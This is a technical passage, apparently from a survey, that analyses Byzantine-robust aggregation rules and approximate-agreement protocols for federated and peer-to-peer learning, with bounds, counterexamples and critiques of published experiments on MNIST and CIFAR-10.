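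Cambus and colleagues add that the result also holds for Multi-Krum, because it gives the same output as Krum on n − f vectors. That is true only if Multi-Krum selects a single vector. With its usual setting, it averages n − f vectors, so in this example it returns the exact honest mean. Its output under this setting is always a candidate average, so its ratio for the mean is at most 2. Its ratio for the geometric median is unbounded, but only because a mean and a geometric median usually differ. If Multi-Krum averages more than one but fewer than n − f vectors, it leaves out some of the honest vectors, so its ratio is unbounded for the mean as well.

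The table compares the rules by both measures and by box validity. The ratios are for the mean and allow liars to stay silent.

| Rule | κ | Approximation ratio | Box validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | infinite | below 2 | no |
| Centre of covering ball | infinite | 1 | no |
| Coordinate-wise median | finite, at least 1/3 | unbounded | yes |
| Krum | finite, at least 1 | unbounded | no |
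| Trimmed mean | order f/n | at most 2√min(n, d) | yes |
| MDA | grows with n | 2 | no |
| Smallest variance, or Multi-Krum averaging n − f | order f/n | 2 | no |

The order f/n applies when Byzantine contributors are clearly in the minority. The smallest-variance rule and Multi-Krum both perform well on both measures, and Multi-Krum needs no search. The trimmed mean is better if a false value would be harmful in a coordinate where all honest contributors agree.

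### A ball around the honest vectors

Convex and box validity are sometimes stricter than practice requires. If all honest vectors lie on one line parallel to an axis, both conditions forbid any output off that line, however close. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević et al., 2026) therefore proposes enclosing-ball validity, which requires the output to lie in the smallest ball that contains the honest vectors. This ball differs from the covering ball, which contains candidate averages. Convex validity implies enclosing-ball validity, but box validity guarantees only that the output is within √d radii of the enclosing ball's centre.

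The exact condition is still too strict to guarantee. A counterexample uses three equal discs, each touching the other two. There are two vectors at each point of contact and one on the outer edge of each disc, nine in all. Each disc is then the smallest one containing its five vectors. If four of the nine contributors are Byzantine, any of these groups of five could be the honest one, but no point lies in all three discs. Adding parameters does not help, because the discs become balls that still touch only at single points.

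Cambus and colleagues extend this kind of construction to d + 1 balls and conclude that exact validity is impossible if n ≤ (d + 1)f − d and f ≥ d − 1. Their count is wrong in three or more dimensions, because each ball then holds d − 2 fewer vectors than the n − f it is supposed to enclose. The general limit is therefore unproved, but the coins still show that an honest majority is not enough. Exact validity is possible with more than (d + 1)f contributors, as is convex validity.

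The relaxed version allows the output to be up to c radii from the ball's centre. It is achievable for some c below √2 whenever n > 2f. The server computes the smallest ball around every group of n − f vectors, then picks the point whose worst distance outside any ball, relative to that ball's radius, is as small as possible. With an honest majority, any two groups share a vector, so any two balls meet. In the worst case they only touch, and a theorem about touching spheres gives a bound that simplifies to

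c ≤ √(2k/(k + 1)),

where k is the smaller of d and the number of groups minus one. For the three coins, k is 2 and c is 1.15, which is the distance from a coin's centre to the middle of the gap, in coin radii.

This rule is optimal but has to go through every group. Cambus and colleagues also proved constants for three existing rules:

- MDA: c = 1 + 2f/(n − f);
- geometric median: c = 2(n − f)/(n − 2f);
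- medoid, the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others: c = (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f).

The group that MDA selects has a diameter of at most two radii and contains at least one honest vector. Any Byzantine vector in the group is therefore at most three radii from the centre, and averaging over the group gives the constant.

The constant for the geometric median is much too large. With no liars it is 2, although the geometric median then lies in the convex hull and so in the ball. The earlier picture of unit pulls gives a better value. Seen from a point c radii from the centre, every honest vector lies within a narrow cone around the direction of the centre, so each honest pull has a component of at least √(1 − 1/c²) in that direction. The liars' combined pull is at most f. The pulls can balance only if (n − f)√(1 − 1/c²) ≤ f, and therefore

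c ≤ (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)).

| Liars among ten | Optimal rule, published | MDA | Medoid | Geometric median, published | Geometric median, from pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.5 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.86 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 11 | 6 | 1.34 |

The values for the optimal rule assume a large model. The optimal rule's true constant can be no larger than any other rule's, so the geometric median's new bound also applies to it. When two of ten contributors lie, this bound places the geometric median at most 3 per cent of a radius outside the honest ball in any dimension, and computing the median doesn't require a search through groups.

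Being in or near the ball is a weak guarantee, however. The honest mean can be anywhere in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which lies inside the ball, so the error can be as large as c + 1 radii. This limit is at least two radii, no matter how few workers are Byzantine, while MDA's error, measured in honest diameters, falls in proportion to f/(n − f).

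## Reaching a common average without a server

Without a server, a liar can make the honest machines compute different averages by sending them different numbers, even if every honest machine uses a robust rule. In the seven-number example, suppose the five honest machines send 1 to 5 to everyone and use the trimmed mean. The two liars send −100 to three of the honest machines and 100 to the other two. The first three drop both −100s along with 4 and 5, and get 2. The other two get 4. A server could have computed either answer, but it would have sent the same one to every machine, whereas here the honest machines no longer hold the same model.

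They then compute their next gradients at different models, and the gaps between those models can grow. This is a serious problem with neural networks, because averaging two good models can produce a bad one.

Exact agreement among the machines takes f + 1 rounds of messages even when every message arrives on time, according to Cambus and colleagues. When messages can be delayed without limit, Melnyk notes, no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement if even one machine may crash. Approximate agreement avoids both problems, and its number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

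### One vector per sender

Reliable broadcast stops a liar from giving different vectors to different machines. Melnyk describes a simple version for messages that arrive on time, called consistent broadcast:

1. Every machine sends its vector to all the others.
2. Every machine forwards the whole list of vectors it received.
3. A machine accepts a vector from a sender if at least n − f of the forwarded lists contain it.

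With seven machines, two of them faulty, a machine accepts a sender's vector only if five lists contain it. Suppose two honest machines accepted different vectors from the same sender. Five machines must have reported the first vector and five the second, so at least three reported both. This cannot happen, because an honest machine reports the same single vector to everyone and only two machines are faulty. With six machines, two of them faulty, acceptance takes only four lists. The two groups of four may then share only the two faulty machines, so two honest machines could accept different vectors. The method therefore needs n > 3f.

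It also multiplies the traffic. With ten machines, each one receives about a hundred vectors per round instead of about ten.

A Byzantine machine can still send its vector to some machines and withhold it from others. Full reliable broadcast also solves this problem, because once one honest machine accepts a vector, all of them eventually do. But if messages can be late, machines may still have to act before they all hold the same set of vectors.

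### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reduced what the machines need to two requirements. Let Δ be the largest distance between two honest starting vectors. For any whole number N, a protocol for averaging agreement must give the honest machines outputs such that

- no two of them are more than Δ/2ᴺ apart;
- their average is at most CΔ from the honest mean.

The averaging constant C is the same for every N, so extra rounds improve agreement but not accuracy. If the protocol uses randomness, both limits apply to the expected squares. The outputs do not have to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, so the number of machines need not exceed (d + 1)f.

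For any chosen δ > 0, collaborative learning requires the honest machines to end with models within about δ of each other. It also requires the gradient of the honest loss at the average of those models to have norm at most about (1 + δ)CK, where K is the largest distance between two honest machines' gradients at the same model.

A protocol for averaging agreement turns into a training method as follows. All machines start from the same model, and in round t:

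1. Each machine computes a gradient at its own model.
2. The machines run averaging agreement on the gradients with N = log₂ t, rounded up. Their results then differ by at most 1/t of the gradients' diameter.
3. Each machine takes a step with its own result.
4. The machines run averaging agreement on the models with N = 1, which halves the distance between them.

Step 4 keeps the models close together by halving the gap between them in every round. If steps 2 and 3 add at most A/t to the gap in round t, the total gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. Without step 4, the gap could grow to A(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit. Once the models are close and the batches are large, the honest gradients are at most about K apart, so the error in each step is at most about CK. Training can then stall only where the honest gradient has length at most about CK.

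The proof requires the number of rounds to grow as 1/δ³ and the batch size as 1/δ², so making δ ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many rounds, with batches a hundred times as large. If all honest machines draw from the same distribution, they can skip step 2, and the gradient itself falls to δ.

Conversely, a learning method can be used to average the vectors x₁, x₂, … by giving machine j the loss ½‖θ − xⱼ‖². The gradient of this loss is θ − xⱼ, so K equals Δ. At the machines' average model, the gradient of the honest loss is that model minus the honest mean. If the method reduces this gradient to at most (1 + δ)CK, the average model is therefore within (1 + δ)CΔ of the honest mean.

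The proof of this direction has a small gap. It chooses δ in proportion to Δ, but the machines cannot measure Δ when some of them lie, so they would need to know a positive lower bound on it. The impossibility results below still carry over to learning, because the same constructions work with these quadratic losses as δ goes to zero.

### Repeating MDA

The first protocol of El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeats minimum-diameter averaging. In each round, a machine waits for n − f vectors, finds the subset of n − 2f vectors with the smallest diameter, and sends that subset's average in the next round.

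To see why the outputs move together, compare the groups that two honest machines choose:

- Each group contains at least n − 3f honest vectors. There are n − f honest vectors in total, so at most 2f in each group are missing from the other, and any two of these are at most Δ apart.
- Each group also contains up to f false vectors, which may differ between the machines. The groups share an honest vector, so, as in the earlier proof for MDA, a false vector in one is at most 2Δ from one in the other.

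The two averages are therefore at most (2f · Δ + f · 2Δ)/(n − 2f) apart, which means that each round multiplies the diameter by at most

4f/(n − 2f).

This factor is 4/5 for n = 7f and 1/2 for n = 10f. It is below 1 only if n > 6f, and MDA does fail at n = 6f. Suppose one of six machines is a liar and the honest ones hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The liar sends the two machines at −1 a number just above −2, and one of the 1s reaches them late, so they receive roughly −2, −1, −1, 0 and 1. MDA drops the 1 because that leaves the smallest diameter. The other four numbers average about −1, so these machines barely move. The liar does the reverse to the machines at 1. By choosing its numbers close enough to −2 and 2, it can keep the two groups apart for any number of rounds fixed in advance.

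When one of seven machines is Byzantine, the proof uses 35 rounds to shrink the diameter by a factor of 1,024, and the proven averaging constant is a poor 2.67. The constant improves to 0.032 with one Byzantine machine among 100.

When messages may be late, no protocol can have a constant below 2f/(n − f), which is 0.020 for one liar in 100 machines. A case with ten machines and one liar shows where the 2 comes from. Seven honest machines hold 0 and two hold 1. The liar sends 0, and one of the 1s is late, so some machines see eight 0s and a single 1. They would see the same values if the 1 were the lie and every honest machine held 0, so they must output 0. The other honest machines must agree with them, although the honest mean is 2/9. If no message were late, the same kind of argument would give a bound of only 1/9. As liars become rare, MDA's constant approaches 1.5 times the 2f/(n − f)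 bound.

A faster variant avoids the search through groups. Each machine discards the f received vectors farthest from its own and averages the rest, which takes time proportional to d times the number of vectors. This variant requires n ≥ 7f + 1 and has the same constant as MDA when Byzantine machines are rare. It also assumes that an honest machine's own data and computation are sound, but a faulty chip can go undetected.

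### Trimmed means after reliable broadcast

The second protocol tolerates more Byzantine machines. It combines reliable broadcast with a mechanism that Abraham, Amit and Dolev introduced in 2004, which ensures that any two honest machines share at least n − f vectors. Each machine then computes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, and the machines repeat the procedure.

In each coordinate, a machine keeps at most n − 2f values after trimming, and any two machines share at least n − 3f of them. Their kept values therefore differ in at most f places, and all lie within the range of the honest machines' values, so each round multiplies that range by at most f/(n − 2f). This bound is below 1 whenever n > 3f. With seven machines, one of them faulty, it is 1/5, and 11 rounds are enough to shrink the range by a factor of 1,024, although each round takes several exchanges of messages.

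A few of these rounds are needed only because the method works coordinate by coordinate. The diagonal of the box around h honest vectors can be up to 2√h times their diameter, and the same factor enters the averaging constant, 4f/√h. With one Byzantine node in 100, this constant is 0.40, more than ten times MDA's.

When messages can be late, no protocol works for n ≤ 3f. Suppose two of six machines are faulty and send false values, and messages between two pairs of honest machines are late. A machine in the first pair must move on after receiving four messages, two 0s from its own pair and two 100s from the faulty machines. Either pair of values could be false, so the machine must output 0 in case the 100s are false and 100 in case the 0s are false, which is impossible.

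### Two thresholds for messages on time

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state in their conclusion that the two protocols need only n ≥ 4f + 1 and n ≥ 2f + 1 if no message is late. The second figure seems to contradict Lamport and colleagues, who require more than two-thirds of the machines to be honest even when every message is on time.

A textbook argument for the stricter limit uses three machines, A, B and C, one of which is Byzantine. Adding a second copy of each gives six machines, connected in a ring in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. The originals start with 0 and the copies start with 1. Each machine runs the protocol with its two neighbours as though they were the other two machines from the original three.

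Any two neighbours in the ring receive the same messages as two honest machines in a group of three whose third machine is Byzantine and simulates the rest of the ring. B and C both start with 0, so C must output 0. A′ and B′ both start with 1, so A′ must output 1. But C and A′ are also neighbours, so their outputs must be close, which is a contradiction. Replacing each machine with a group of f machines extends the argument to n = 3f.

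The argument fails if machines can sign their messages. C would then have to show A and B conflicting messages that carry other machines' signatures, which it cannot forge. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages remove the two-thirds requirement. With signatures, or a physical channel on which everyone hears the same thing, all honest machines can obtain the same list in time and apply the same rule to get the same output. The only remaining requirement is an honest majority, which a system with a server also requires.

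The condition n ≥ 2f + 1 is correct if messages arrive on time and either signatures or the channel provide reliable broadcast. If the machines have to build reliable broadcast from ordinary messages, they need n ≥ 3f + 1. This holds even though each machine in this model knows who sent it a message directly, because it cannot prove to a third machine what it received.

### Medians that never meet

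The machines' values may never converge under the variant of MDA that outputs the geometric median of the most compact group. Cambus and colleagues show this with a construction that works even with reliable broadcast and no delays.

Suppose that 20 of 100 machines are Byzantine, and that 40 honest machines hold 0 and 40 hold 1. Ten Byzantine machines send 0, but only to the machines that hold 0. The other ten send 1, but only to the machines that hold 1. An honest machine at 0 then receives fifty 0s and forty 1s and must choose 80 of these values. Every group of 80 has diameter 1. About one group in 560 leaves out ten 0s and so has as many 0s as 1s. Every other group has more 0s, so its median is 0 and a machine that chooses it stays at 0. The machines at 1 stay at 1 for the same reason, and the Byzantine machines can repeat the attack.

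MDA would bring the machines closer together on this list. A machine at 0 that chose all fifty 0s and thirty 1s would move to 0.375, and a machine at 1 that chose all fifty 1s and thirty 0s would move to 0.625. A mean shifts a little whenever one of its vectors changes, but a median can stay the same even when a large minority of them change.

Cambus and colleagues use the box algorithm instead, and state a theorem that it halves the longest side of the box around the honest vectors in every round. The idea is sound for the trimmed box. In a coordinate where the honest values run from 0 to 1, every machine's trimmed interval lies between 0 and 1. If n > 3f, all these intervals share some point z. Each interval's midpoint is then between z/2 and (z + 1)/2, so any two midpoints differ by at most 1/2.

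However, the algorithm outputs the midpoint of the region where the trimmed box overlaps the box around the candidate averages or medians. The printed proof does not cover this step, and the overlaps need not share a point.

For the version with averages, suppose two of ten machines lie, seven honest ones hold 0 and one holds 1. One liar sends −100 to half of the honest machines, which trim everything except 0 and output 0. The other liar sends 100 to the rest. Their trimmed interval runs from 0 to 1 and their averages start at 0.125, so they output 0.5625, the midpoint of 0.125 and 1. The outputs therefore differ by slightly more than half the original range. At most f honest values lie beyond either end of a trimmed interval, which can be used to show that each round multiplies the range by at most (1 + f/h)/2. This factor is below 3/4 when n > 3f.

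The version with geometric medians can do worse. Suppose one of eight honest vectors has 1 in some coordinate, and the other seven have 0 there and surround it at a large distance in the other coordinates. The first vector is then their geometric median. Machines that receive nothing from a liar output 1 in that coordinate, while machines that receive one large negative value output 0. With about 400 coordinates, this can happen even if the honest vectors differ by at most 1 in every coordinate, so a round may not shrink the longest side.

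A simple repair is to use the overlap in the first round and the midpoint of the trimmed box in later rounds. Each later round then halves every side. The outputs stay inside the box around all the candidates, so the approximation ratio of 2√d still holds.

### Shrinking a ball

Earlier protocols for convex validity converged slowly. Melnyk lists protocols that multiplied the disagreement in each round by 1 − 1/n, the d-th root of 1/2, and √(7/8) ≈ 0.935. The last takes between ten and eleven rounds to halve the disagreement. Melnyk's own protocol has a factor of 1/√2 and halves the disagreement in two rounds, but it still needs n > (d + 1)f. The best known lower bound on the factor per round for any protocol is 1/2.

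Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, removed the dependence on d by asking only that outputs stay near the smallest ball around the honest vectors. In each round, after consistent broadcast, a machine does the following:

1. It computes the smallest ball around every group of at least n − f received vectors.
2. It multiplies the radius of each ball by a factor λ and finds the region that all the enlarged balls share.
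3. It outputs the centre of the smallest ball around that region.

The balls must be enlarged because the original ones may have no common point. By the inflation theorem, if every β balls in a finite family share a point, multiplying all the radii by √(β/(β − 1)) makes the whole family share a point, in any dimension. With n > 3f, any three groups leave out at most 3f machines in total, so some machine's vector belongs to all three. The theorem therefore applies with β = 3, and λ = √(3/2), or about 1.22, is enough.

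The proof is easiest to follow when all the balls have the same radius R. We enlarge them by the same factor until they first share a point x, and call that factor λ.

1. Some balls only just reach x. The directions from x to their centres must cancel out when suitably weighted, or else a small move of x would bring it closer to all of those centres at once.
2. Draw β of these directions at random, using the same weights. The directions are independent and average zero, so the squared length of their mean is 1/β on average. Some choice of β balls therefore has a mean direction with squared length of at most 1/β.
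3. Those balls shared a point y before the enlargement, so the average squared distance from y to their centres is at most R².
4. The centres all lie λR from x in nearly balanced directions, so the average squared distance from any point to them is at least λ²R²(1 − 1/β). Comparing this with step 3 gives λ² ≤ β/(β − 1).

The rate of convergence then follows from a short calculation. Let C and R be the centre and radius of the honest ball, and let p be a point in every machine's region. That region lies inside the enlarged honest ball. If a machine outputs c and its final ball has radius r, then ‖c − C‖² + r² ≤ λ²R², and p is at most r from c. Therefore

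‖c − C‖² + ‖c − p‖² ≤ λ²R².

The left side is at least 2‖c − a‖², where a is the midpoint between C and p. Every output is therefore within λR/√2 of the same point a, so the radius of the new honest ball is at most λ/√2 times the old radius. For λ = √(3/2), this factor is √3/2, or about 0.866.

The table compares the rates. The entry for the trimmed box assumes the repair above.

| Protocol | Late messages allowed | Requires | What shrinks | Factor per round |
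|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | yes | n > 6f | diameter | 4f/(n − 2f) |
| Trimmed mean | yes | n > 3f | range in each coordinate | f/(n − 2f) |
| Enclosing balls | yes | n > 4f | radius | 0.968 |
| MDA, as published | no | n > 4f | diameter | 2/3 |
| Trimmed box | no | n > 3f | range in each coordinate | 1/2 |
| Enclosing balls | no | n > 3f | radius | 0.866 |

Each round of MDA shrinks a diameter, while each round of the ball method shrinks a radius, so the two are not directly comparable. Over many rounds the difference hardly matters, because the diameter of a set is always between √2 and 2 times the radius of its smallest enclosing ball. With n just above 4f, β is 4 and the ball method's factor improves to 0.816. It then takes 35 rounds to shrink the radius a thousandfold, while MDA takes 18 rounds to shrink the diameter by the same factor.

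The ball method tolerates more liars than MDA, but the published threshold for MDA exaggerates this advantage. If liars can send different vectors to different machines, MDA's factor when messages arrive on time is 3f/(n − f), which is below 1 only for n > 4f. Consistent broadcast prevents this, so any two machines' groups share at least n − 2f of the n vectors, and the same counting gives a factor of 2f/(n − f). This equals the published 2/3 at n = 4f but stays below 1 for any n > 3f. With ten machines and three liars, it is 0.857, slightly better than the ball method's 0.866. MDA becomes slow only in larger networks close to the limit, because its factor at n = 3f + 1 is 2f/(2f + 1), which approaches 1 as f grows.

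Agreement alone doesn't determine where the machines end up, since the ball around the honest vectors can drift a little in every round. Milentijević and Schmid prove that their ball method keeps outputs within √6, or about 2.45, original radii of the original centre. For MDA they derive bounds of 7 radii with messages on time and 11 with late ones, by assuming each output can move a full diameter per round. But at most f of the n − f vectors in MDA's average are false, so an output can move outward by at most f/(n − f) diameters per round. Summing over the rounds gives a bound of (n − f)/(n − 3f) radii, which is 3 at n = 4f. With late messages and n = 7f, the same correction reduces 11 to 3. The ball method is still clearly better when n is close to 3f, since MDA's bound is 7 radii with three faulty machines among ten.

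### Machines that reach only their neighbours

All these protocols let every machine send messages to every other. In a sparse network, a machine receives messages only from its neighbours, and the links between honest machines matter as much as the number of Byzantine machines.

Suppose 100 honest machines form two groups of 50. Each honest machine has links to the rest of its group and to five machines in the other group, and five Byzantine machines have links to all 100. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 1. Every honest machine repeatedly replaces its value with a trimmed mean of its own and its neighbours' values, dropping the five highest and five lowest. The Byzantine machines send 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. Each machine in the first group receives exactly five 1s, drops them and stays at 0. The second group stays at 1 for the same reason. Five Byzantine machines,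 less than 5 per cent of the total, can therefore block agreement forever. The honest machines could avoid this by relaying each other's vectors along enough separate routes that the correct copies outnumber the corrupted ones, but this takes many more messages.

Relaying has limits too. Suppose there are three groups of 50 machines, and each machine is linked to everyone in its own group and to five machines in each of the others. If one whole group is Byzantine, every honest machine still has 54 honest neighbours and only five Byzantine ones. But the ring argument for three single machines also applies to these groups, so no protocol can guarantee agreement without signatures.

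Algebraic connectivity is a standard measure of how well connected a network is. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each machine's number of links on the diagonal and −1 in the entries for each linked pair. For the two honest groups it is 10, twice the number of lying neighbours per machine. A guarantee that depends only on these two numbers must therefore require the honest network's connectivity to be more than twice the number of lying neighbours. When every machine is linked to every other, the connectivity is h and each honest machine has f lying neighbours, so the condition becomes h > 2f, or n > 3f.

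## Accuracy tests against minimum-diameter averaging and the plain mean

The guarantees so far limit the error of an estimate under the worst possible attack, but they don't measure how many images the trained model will classify correctly. Two 2025 papers by Cambus, Melnyk, Milentijević and Schmid contain the most direct tests against minimum-diameter averaging. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* tests training both with a server and among peers. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* tests training only with a server, but with up to three Byzantine clients. Both papers rely on a single attack.

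### Flipping the sign

In the sign-flip attack, each Byzantine worker computes the gradient on its own data, multiplies it by −1 and sends the result. The attack requires no information about the other vectors. The false vector has the same length as the true one, so the server can't detect it by its length.

This is a mild attack on the plain mean. Suppose all contributors have the same data and there is little noise, so that every honest contributor sends g and every liar sends −g. The plain mean is then

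(1 − 2f/n)g,

which is 0.8g for one liar among ten and 0.6g for two. The direction is still right, and a higher learning rate would make up for the shorter step. A liar that also lengthens its vector does far more damage. If one of ten sends −10g, the mean is −0.1g and the model climbs the loss. But as Cambus and colleagues point out, a longer false vector is also easier to remove.

The attack does more harm when contributors hold different data. The plain mean is then the gradient of the honest contributors' losses minus the Byzantine contributors' losses, so training makes the model worse on the Byzantine contributors' data. Honest contributors can outweigh this only if they hold enough data similar to it.

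### Ten contributors and ten digits

Both papers use ten contributors, a small three-layer network and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in a version with 42,000 images. The agreement paper adds CIFAR-10 and a medium-sized convolutional network. The images are divided among contributors in three ways:

- Uniform: every contributor gets a similar mixture of digits.
- Mild skew: each digit's images go out in ten parts, eight with 10 per cent of them, one with 5 per cent and one with 15 per cent.
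- Extreme skew: the images are sorted by digit and cut into 20 pieces, and each contributor gets two pieces at random, so it sees about two digits.

Mild skew is very close to uniform, so only the extreme split really tests heterogeneous data.

The table gives the agreement paper's results. "Compact median" is the variant of MDA that outputs the geometric median of the most compact group. One box column uses averages and the other uses geometric medians. Multi-Krum averages three vectors here.

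| Setting | MDA | Compact median | Box, averages | Box, medians | Multi-Krum | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, MNIST, uniform or mild skew, one liar | over 91% | over 91% | over 91% | over 91% | good | good |
| Server, MNIST, extreme skew, two liars | fails | highest, but unstable | 57% | 57% | 39% | 30% |
| Server, CIFAR-10 | over 67% | over 67% | over 67% | over 67% | 64% | 55% |
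| Peers, MNIST, mild skew, one liar | fails | 77.8% | fails | 78.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Peers, MNIST, mild skew, two liars | fails | 65%, unstable | fails | 62% | not tested | not tested |

With a server and nearly uniform data, the choice among MDA and the box rules hardly matters. The centroid paper also reports that, on uniform data, MDA and the box algorithm both exceeded 90 per cent accuracy with one, two or three Byzantine nodes. Mild skew lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when there was more than one Byzantine node. The only sign of trouble was that MDA's accuracy jumped by up to seven points between rounds 220 and 270 with three Byzantine nodes and mild skew.

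### Extreme skew

Under extreme skew with one Byzantine node, Cambus and colleagues measured 82 per cent accuracy for MDA and 76 per cent for the box algorithm. With two Byzantine nodes, MDA became unstable and did not converge, while the box algorithm reached 57 per cent. Both algorithms failed with three.

The box algorithm may have lost accuracy because the liars' reversed gradients cancelled the honest gradients for some digits. There are about two pieces per digit, so when a liar holds pieces of two different digits, about one honest piece of each remains. The liar's gradients roughly cancel the honest ones for those two digits, and the model learns only the other eight. If it classifies 95 per cent of those correctly, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 = 76 per cent. Two liars can cancel four digits, which leaves 0.6 × 95 = 57 per cent. Both figures match the measurements exactly, but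 the calculation is for the plain mean, and the match could be a coincidence. Accuracies for each digit would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper does not report them.

If the explanation is right, the box algorithm gave little protection in this test, and the plain mean might have done about as well. Removing only the Byzantine nodes would still leave data for every digit, unless one of them held both pieces of a digit's data.

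Krum and Multi-Krum are at a disadvantage under extreme skew. Krum uses a single contributor's vector in each round, so each update reflects only about two digits, and Multi-Krum with three vectors covers at most about six. Neither exceeded 50 per cent accuracy even with one Byzantine contributor. Cambus and colleagues give the same explanation, that these rules average too few vectors that are too far apart. But three is an unfavourable setting for Multi-Krum. With its usual setting of n − f, it would average eight or nine of the ten vectors, so the test is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use.

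Cambus and colleagues also argue that the ranking under extreme skew reflects their theory. The compact median, which did best, has an approximation ratio of 2. They put the ratio of the box rule with medians at √10, or about 3.16, and the ratios of Krum and Multi-Krum are unbounded.

This argument has two problems. The ratio of √10 does not follow from the proven bound of 2√d, which is 200 for a model with 10,000 parameters. More importantly, MDA also has a ratio of 2, measured against the mean, and it failed in the same test, so the approximation ratio cannot explain why the compact median came first and MDA last. The two methods select a group in the same way and differ only in that MDA then takes the group's mean and the compact median takes its median. This difference may matter more, because a median limits the influence of each false vector left in the group.

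The robustness coefficient κ doesn't predict the order either. With two Byzantine contributors among ten, the proven ranges of κ for MDA and Krum overlap, so neither is provably better. Both guarantees also scale with the spread of the honest vectors, which is large when each contributor has only two digits. MDA's failure is therefore consistent with its guarantee, although the guarantee doesn't imply it.

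### Averaging models instead of gradients

Many systems average the contributors' parameters, rather than their gradients, after some local training. The centroid paper tested this on uniform data. Without Byzantine contributors, minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) and the box algorithm both exceeded 97 per cent accuracy. With one Byzantine contributor, MDA failed to converge, and the box algorithm's accuracy fell markedly.

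This is hard to reconcile with the theory. With one Byzantine contributor among ten, MDA's error is at most 2/9 of the largest distance between two honest vectors. Contributors that have the same kind of data and start each round from the same model should end up with similar parameters, so the error should be small. If the Byzantine contributor reversed the sign of its parameters, its vector would usually be far from all the others and MDA would drop it. If it reversed only its local training steps, MDA might keep its vector, but the 2/9 bound would still apply.

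The failure may have occurred because local training moved the honest models far apart, or because of a problem in the implementation. Cambus and colleagues do not explain it, so it justifies testing MDA on parameters before using it, but not yet ruling it out.

### The rule that needed 40,000 rounds

The centre of the covering ball has the best possible approximation ratio, 1. In the centroid paper, training with it took 40,000 rounds to pass 77 per cent accuracy on uniform data, even without Byzantine faults. MDA and the box algorithm needed far fewer rounds, so Cambus and colleagues did not test the centre under attack.

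This experiment had no Byzantine outliers, so the abstract's explanation that good approximation gives poor results because of "possible Byzantine outliers" does not apply to it. Nor does the experiment show that a good ratio is useless in practice, because the ratio cannot have slowed training down. Leaving f vectors out of an average of n moves the average by at most f/(n − f) times the largest distance of any vector from the overall mean. Every candidate average is therefore within that limit of the plain mean, and so is the centre of the ball around them. If the server allows for one Byzantine worker in ten, the limit is one-ninth of the largest distance.

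Without liars, the rule should behave almost like plain averaging, which trains quickly on uniform data. The slow training may come from how the experiment computed the ball or set the learning rate. In theory, liars can move the rule's output almost anywhere, which is a much better reason to avoid it.

### Among peers

The results without a server are the most surprising. With one liar and mild skew, MDA and the box algorithm with averages both failed, although with a server they exceeded 91 per cent on the same kind of data. The two median-based rules reached about 78 per cent. Under extreme skew, the median-based rules failed as well. (The introduction to the agreement paper credits the box rule with medians with over 78 per cent "in all settings", which these failures and the CIFAR-10 results contradict.)

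In each training round t, the machines exchange and aggregate their gradients about log t times to bring them closer together. This repetition is dangerous for the plain mean. Suppose that nine honest machines start with the same gradient g and that a liar sends −g in every exchange. After k exchanges, the honest machines hold

(2 · 0.9ᵏ − 1)g.

This is 0.8g after one exchange, as with a server, but becomes negative at the seventh. If the number of exchanges is log₂ t rounded up, as in the protocol of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, it is negative from round 65 onwards, and the models then move in a direction that increases the loss. If the liar instead reverses the current average each time, the gradient shrinks to about a fifth of its length after seven exchanges but keeps its direction. Plain averaging is therefore weaker among peers than with a server, even under the same mild attack. Cambus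 and colleagues included the plain mean and the plain geometric median in their comparison among peers, but they don't give a separate accuracy for either in their discussion.

The same calculation does not explain why MDA and the box algorithm failed, because both rules ignore a single vector that points the other way once the honest machines hold nearly equal vectors.

Cambus and colleagues found that after round 100 some individual models learned well and others did not. They suggest that the machines agreed on vectors that did not suit all of them, which worsened the models and, in turn, the next gradients. But in this attack a Byzantine machine sends the same vector to everyone. If every message arrives, all honest machines aggregate the same ten vectors and take the same step, apart from ties, so models that start out equal stay equal.

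The models must therefore have started from different parameters, or the machines must have received different messages or broken ties differently. Any of these differences would matter, because the machines share only gradients. In the protocol of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, all machines start from the same model and also average their models in every round, which keeps the models close to one another. The mean-based rules may have failed because the test left out this averaging. The median-based rules did better under the same conditions, but the test doesn't show that means fail among peers in general.

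It also doesn't test the main theoretical objection to the compact median, that liars can keep the machines' vectors apart forever by withholding their own from some machines. Sign-flipping liars withhold nothing, so the 77.8 per cent isn't evidence that the rule is safe against liars that withhold vectors.

### Five attacks instead of one

Allouah and colleagues ran a broader test of their nearest-neighbour mixing. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 contributors, four of them liars, very uneven data and momentum at the contributors. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and five attacks:

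- "a little is enough", which hides a shift within the honest noise;
- Fall of Empires, in which the liars send the honest mean multiplied by a negative number;
- sign flipping;
- label flipping, in which the liars train on wrong labels;
- Mimic, in which the liars copy an honest contributor and so give its data too much weight.

For the first two attacks, the size of the false values was also optimised. The experiments tested the plain mean only without Byzantine workers, where it reached 98 per cent accuracy, and did not include MDA. The table shows the average of each run's best accuracy.

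| Rule | Sign flip | "Little" attack | Worst of five attacks | Worst after bucketing | Worst after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 51% | 10% | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 92% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 28% | 69% | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 76% | 27% | 43% | 79% |

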